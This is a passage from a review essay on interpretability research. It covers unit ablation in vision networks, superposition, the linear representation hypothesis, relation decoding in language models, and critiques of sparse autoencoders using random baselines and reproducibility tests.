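This need not contradict the 2023 result, which concerned units drawn at random from much smaller models. If clear units become more numerous but make up a smaller share of the total, a random sample won't look any clearer. The evidence for the matches is better than the evidence for selectivity, because the matches depend on activations across the whole range. Dravid and colleagues tested whether a unit responds to a single feature by having the language model GPT-5.4 look only at the pictures that activated it most strongly. That test could miss the failures that appeared at the 99th percentile.

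Other recent work also relies on the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) searched 24,576 units of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, for units whose top pictures contain few different features, which it called selective. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled the units of several vision transformers from their top pictures and dropped labels below a minimum score, because not every unit has a clear one. This removes the vaguest labels, but even a high score is little evidence that a label fits the pictures that activate the unit more weakly. The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues did test people on recent vision transformers, but it used directions from sparse autoencoders instead of single units.

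### Removing units

To find out what a unit does for the network, researchers set it to zero and measure the damage, a procedure called ablation.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that studying highly selective units might be misleading, and that such units might even harm a network.

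Morcos and colleagues acknowledged an important limit of their work, that they measured selectivity for classes and not features. A unit that detected lamps perfectly in a scene network would have low class selectivity, because it would respond to bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms. Low class selectivity also doesn't mean that a unit carries little information. When they trained networks with batch normalisation, class selectivity fell, but the units carried more information about the classes as a whole.

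Zhou and colleagues answered in the same year by measuring the loss of accuracy for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because it is the average over all the classes, so losing 23 points in one class lowers it by only 23/365, or 0.06 points.

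For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The worst of 365 classes is bound to show some loss, especially with only 200 test pictures per class, so Zhou and colleagues also rotated the layer at random and removed the rotated directions in the same way. The worst losses were then smaller. The damage also matched the labels reasonably well. From a unit's IoU scores with the labelled concepts, a simple classifier correctly predicted which class would lose the most accuracy for 38.67% of units in networks it had not seen, compared with 0.27% for a random guess.

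Zhou and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible. They too found that selective units matter less for overall accuracy, but more for particular classes. However, a network can work without concentrating the information about a class in a few units. Randomly switching off half of the layer's units during training spread this information over many units and left fewer interpretable ones, but lowered accuracy by only 2%.

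Bau and colleagues extended this test to groups of units in VGG-16. For each scene class, they ranked the last convolutional layer's 512 units by how much removing each one hurt recognition of that class. The four most important units for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%, changed as follows:

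| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| none | 81.4% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| all but the 20 most important | 77.7% |

When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important units for each class, average accuracy across all 365 classes fell to 53.0%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered average accuracy by only 3.6 points. They ranked the units using the training pictures and measured accuracy on new ones, so they didn't just select units that happened to matter for the test pictures. The experiment shows that recognising a class depends on a small group of units. It is less direct evidence for the labels, because a unit labelled "snow" might help the network recognise ski resorts by responding to something else, such as bright slopes.

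A network that generates pictures allows a more direct test, because researchers can remove units and see what disappears. Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a generator of outdoor church scenes, and more than half of the area covered by trees vanished. The other objects stayed, and the generator drew the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, often in place of a window, but not to trees or the sky. These units help to produce the objects in their labels, but no single unit is solely responsible. In a generator of kitchens, a threshold on one window unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator also drew some windows while that unit was inactive.

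## Concept directions in current models

For some units, even the inputs that activate them most fit no single description. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a GoogLeNet unit that is activated most by pictures that include both dog noses and metal poles. In GPT-2 Medium, a language model, one unit responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Such units are evidence against the claim that each unit detects one concept, but not against the claim that a concept is a direction, because a direction can involve many units. For this reason, much of the work on language models studies directions.

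### More features than units

The usual explanation for units with several meanings is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions. With two units, only two directions can be perpendicular, but the layer can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the feature at (1, 0) is present, with strength 1, the dot products of the activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature strengths.

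If two of the three features are present, the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the output still shows which two are present. If all three are present, their directions cancel out. Superposition therefore works only when few features occur at once. It also produces units with several meanings, since each of the two units here helps represent at least two features.

Feature directions can overlap much less in larger spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of units, even if the network has to read each feature with a weighted sum. Activations can be sums of feature directions without meeting that requirement. In the two-unit example, the weighted sums give −0.5 for absent features, and this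 error disappears only when negative values are removed.

Black and colleagues point out that such non-linear steps can also make a direction's meaning depend on its strength. Doubling a layer's activations in a purely linear network would double the outputs and leave the predicted class the same, but in a real network it can push later units past their thresholds and change what the later layers represent. When they scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They propose describing networks by regions of the space within which the same units are active, although the number of these regions grows exponentially and they are much harder to reason about. They also accept that some directions have a clear meaning, and the network did still classify the cougar as a big cat. Their objection seems mainly a reason to state the range of strengths over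 which a direction keeps its meaning.

### What it means for a concept to be a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch found in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) that researchers had used it in three senses. It can mean that pairs of words whose members differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", have parallel offsets. It can mean that a weighted sum of activations predicts the concept, which is what a linear probe tests. Or it can mean that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept without changing others.

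Park and colleagues connect the three through the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it also has a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

so the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). In their definition, a direction g represents gender if every offset from a male word to its female counterpart is a positive multiple of g. Suppose the offset is 2g from "king" to "queen" and 1.5g from "man" to "woman". The log odds of the female word are then 2 λ(x) · g and 1.5 λ(x) · g, so the same weighted sum of λ(x) predicts gender for both pairs.

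Changing the output may take a different vector. Suppose the offset for gender is (1, 0), and the offset for capitalisation, from "king" to "King", is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ(x) raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it raises those of "King" by 1 as well. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on "queen" and none on "King". To use one vector for both purposes, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with one that makes independent concepts perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance of all the word vectors:

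⟨u, v⟩ = u · Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Stretching the word vectors along one axis and shrinking the text vectors along it by the same factor changes no prediction, so training does not determine the scaling. The same is true of the recommendation models that Steck and colleagues studied. This rescaling keeps parallel offsets between word vectors parallel, but it can change the angle between perpendicular ones. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations are considered equivalent.

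### Old and new controls

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They took 22 of the concepts from BATS, four from pairs of languages such as English and French, and one from common and rare synonyms. For each word pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the pair's own offset pointed along that average. They did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs were clearly better aligned than the random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts.

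Random pairs are a weak control, and the analogy test has long had the same problem. Offsets between mismatched countries and capitals would probably also align with the average offset better than random ones do. The experiment therefore supports a direction that separates capitals from countries, but it can't show that this direction leads from each country to its own capital. When Fournier and colleagues compared true pairs with shuffled ones in GPT-2's fixed word vectors, encyclopedic relations scored hardly above chance.

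Park and colleagues also avoided an old fault of analogy tests, which didn't allow the words in the question as answers. They gave the model the words "Long live the", added increasing amounts of the gender vector, and ranked the whole vocabulary. "King" came first at the start, but "queen" soon overtook it, and at the largest amount "king" was no longer among the five most likely words. The formula for the log odds already makes such an effect likely, because the researchers changed λ(x), which the model uses only for dot products with the word vectors. So although the result looks much better than the original "queen" result, it gives little evidence about whether earlier layers use the direction. Park and colleagues say that they don't address those layers.

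They also found that most of their 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, as they had predicted for independent concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that this is trivial in a space with so many dimensions, and report similar results from random data. They challenge the LLaMA-2 paper, but their main target is a later one, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* by Park et al., which extends the definition to concepts without an opposite, such as being an animal, and tests it on more than 900 WordNet concepts.

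The objection is strong against the perpendicular directions but much weaker against the parallel offsets, because random offsets would be nearly perpendicular to one another rather than parallel. Park and colleagues also found that related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped more than unrelated ones, which there would be no reason to expect if the vectors were random.

There is more evidence for weighted sums that predict a concept. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites linear probes that predict places and dates from a model's activations, and one that distinguishes true statements from false ones across different topics. Success on new topics makes it less likely that a probe has merely learned the subject matter of its examples. It still shows only that the activations encode the information in a simple form, not that the model uses it.

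### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked at how language models complete facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation by

o ≈ W s + b

where s is the vector for the subject, such as the company, o is the vector from which the model produces its answer, W is a table of weights and b is an offset. The word2vec rule is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged. A general W can also rotate the space, so it could describe the step from each month to the next, which has no common offset.

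Hernandez and colleagues measured how often the approximation gave the same answer as the model. The approximation did better than random guessing and predicted the model's answers on most relations, but it failed on some. For company chief executives, no linear method they tried matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies. GPT-J evidently has this information and retrieves it in some more complicated way.

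Hernandez and colleagues included baselines that the first analogy studies lacked. They tried decoding s unchanged, which resembles Linzen's nearest-neighbour rule, and adding an offset without W. Both did poorly, so neither closeness between the subject and the answer nor a single offset can explain the full map's success. The test also requires the right answer for each subject, so a map that had learned only that the answer is some capital city would do badly. On these points the evidence is clearly better than a 3CosAdd score, although it supports a looser claim than that of parallel offsets. Researchers are still working out which relations a linear map can decode, for example in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026).

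Offsets do appear in some tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters continuing patterns from examples in the prompt. When the task was to name a country's capital, capitalize a word or put a verb in the past tense, they found that a key part of the computation was adding a vector. The feedforward networks, the parts of each layer that process each position separately, typically do the adding. This goes beyond the results for word2vec, which never adds an offset during training.

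Hernandez and colleagues' poor results for a plain offset need not contradict this finding. Merullo and colleagues describe three kinds of task, two of which change only a word's form, and say that models "sometimes" work this way. Feedforward networks always add something to a running vector, so the finding is relevant to common offsets only to the extent that the same addition turns both Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing.

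### Removing distracting dimensions

A vector inside a language model encodes much more than meaning. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "boat", which refers to a vehicle that floats but is also a lower-case English word that starts with "b" and looks like "coat". They argue that word2vec-style arithmetic works well only in the part of the space that encodes meaning, which would explain why isolating that part raised their accuracy on capital cities. A different set of attention heads, which copies a text's exact tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than their meanings, helped with tasks such as finding a word's first letter.

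*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports a similar result for directions from sparse autoencoders, where parallelograms like the one for "king" and "queen" became clear only after researchers removed distracting dimensions. The study also found that directions that tend to be active together lie closer to each other than they would in a random arrangement.

Irrelevant dimensions could plausibly hide real parallelograms, and Drozd and colleagues found something similar when longer word vectors helped a trained classifier but not the plain offset. But choosing dimensions by how well they bring out a relation is risky, because with thousands of dimensions and a few dozen word pairs, some choice will make almost any set of offsets look more parallel. The improvement is convincing only if it carries over to new pairs and is larger than the improvement for shuffled pairs.

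### Features that form circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) argues that some features can't be single directions. Its best-known example is the days of the week, which form a circle. A single direction can't keep all seven days distinct and in order, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday.

Two directions are enough to describe the circle, so in that sense it is still linear, but they aren't two separate concepts. On a circle of radius 1, the squares of the two coordinates add up to 1, so the coordinates can't vary independently, and rotated axes would describe the circle just as well.

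The work on months in Wikipedia showed that word counts can produce such circles, so the circles are probably a normal result of training on text. They refute only the strong form of the hypothesis, but they are a problem for any method that assumes single directions, which must somehow split a circle into pieces.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Probes and word pairs require a researcher to have a concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder finds directions first and leaves the naming until later. It rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of directions d from a large learned set:

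x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

An encoder computes the strengths z from x with weighted sums and a threshold, so that most of them are zero. A decoder holds the directions. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + p (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and p is the price of using directions. For example, the autoencoder can rebuild the activations (3, 4) from (1, 0) with strength 3 and (0, 1) with strength 4, at a total strength of 7. It can also rebuild them from the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favours the single direction. If that combination is common, it will tend to get a direction of its own. A newer design called TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

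Early autoencoders on small language models found directions for DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers later applied the method to models as large as GPT-4. One autoencoder can have tens of thousands of directions, so researchers now use language models to describe them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) follows a typical procedure. A language model is given up to 15 of the texts that activate a direction most and writes a description of the direction. Another copy of the model then uses the description to sort 100 texts, half of which activate the direction at various strengths, into those that activate it and those that don't.

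This avoids one fault of galleries of top pictures, because the description must also fit weaker activations. But it doesn't reflect how rare a feature is, which is the problem Gale and colleagues found with the Monarch butterfly unit. If a direction is active in only 1% of texts, most texts that fit its description may not activate it, even if the description scores 0.9.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

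A high score also doesn't show that a model learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. The random weights were either the models' actual starting weights or new ones drawn with the same average and spread as the trained weights. A language model described 100 directions from each autoencoder, then predicted which highlighted words in a text activated them.

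Trained and random models scored similarly in many settings, particularly in the largest model, where the curves overlapped. Both scored far above a control that assigned a new random vector to every occurrence of a word and performed near chance.

The control suggests that random models do so well because they still give a word like "serendipity" the same starting vector every time, and some of the structure in the text survives later layers. If the activations are z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, multiplying them by any table of weights W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂), which is a sum of the same few features in new directions. An autoencoder can then find a direction for a single word, which a language model can easily describe. Heap and colleagues tested this idea in small artificial networks and found that random networks may even make their input sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters most.

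One measure did separate trained models from random ones: the entropy of each direction's activation over different words. Entropy is 0 bits if one word accounts for all the activation and 3 bits if eight words contribute equally. In trained models, it rose in later layers, so directions there responded to a wider range of words. In random models, it mostly stayed low. This is fairly good evidence that trained models contain features that random ones lack, even though the difference doesn't appear in the usual scores. However, a direction can have high entropy without being abstract, since the noise control had high entropy too.

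Other comparisons had found clearer gaps between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which description scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and their own gap was also wider for the smallest Pythia models. Autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. A useful chess idea, such as a fork, need not correspond to a rare input the way a word does, so the input contains less meaningful structure for a random network to preserve.

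### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder's weights and trained the directions and thresholds. They used Gemma-2-2B, a model from 2024, and gave the autoencoders 73,728 directions for a layer of 2,304 units. Some of their results are:

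| Measure | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at predicting a concept from one direction (chance is 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

In the editing test, the researchers replaced some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

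The result for single concepts is damaging because finding a direction for a concept means little if random directions predict the concept as well as learned ones do. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of directions, some will match almost any concept by chance. Training made a considerable difference on the other two measures, so their abstract's claim that the baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong for baselines with fully random parts.

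That claim rests largely on a third version, in which training could move each direction as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. This version reproduced 0.79 of the variation, its descriptions scored 0.88 compared with 0.90 for full training, and its editing score was 0.78. But such directions are hardly random. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its start has a remaining part of length 0.6, which training can point anywhere, so the vector can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. A random direction in this space would typically have about 0.02. The results show that an autoencoder can score well without finding exact directions, which is a problem for the scores, but they don't show that it has learned nothing.

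A test on artificial data shows more clearly what can go wrong, because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of four designs reproduced about two thirds of the variation, yet one of these three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Recovery therefore depends heavily on the design and the data, and someone studying a real model can't check which case applies.

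### Different starting points, different features

If a network has one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on its activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They paired each direction in one autoencoder with a direction in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

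Autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where they had 131,000 directions. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had good descriptions. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865.

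A share of 30% or 42% is far more than random directions would produce, since two of them almost never reach a cosine of 0.7 in spaces this large. Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% agreement for smaller autoencoders that used the basic penalty, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this design is more stable than TopK. TopK recovered nearly all the features in the simplest artificial test but is thus less consistent on real models. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise holds that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

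Features that aren't single directions could cause some of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders might divide a curved feature in different ways, as one might approximate a circle with seven points or twelve. Broad features can also split, so a small autoencoder may have one direction for a subject where a larger one has several for its parts. Neither division is necessarily more correct.

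### Replies from the defenders

Neither group that ran random controls rejects the method. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how autoencoders are evaluated, and propose their random versions as a routine check for new designs, much as Fournier and colleagues proposed shuffled pairs for word embeddings.

Peng, Movva and colleagues give another reply in the title of their 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. This division of labour seems reasonable. Researchers looking for ideas can test each one separately, and a second autoencoder that finds different features gives them more ideas to test. If they want to detect a known concept, they can train a probe on labelled examples instead.

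Accepting this reply means giving up a more ambitious hope, though. Paulo and Belrose quote researchers who wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", partly so they could check that a model will never lie. A method that misses different features in each run can't support such a guarantee. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat the directions as a useful way of dividing up the space, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

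Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) designed an autoencoder for large vision models to make the directions more stable. Stability would make results easier to reproduce, but it alone is weak evidence that the directions are meaningful, because autoencoders with the same fixed random directions would agree perfectly. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same random seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and some of the agreement probably came from the shared seed.
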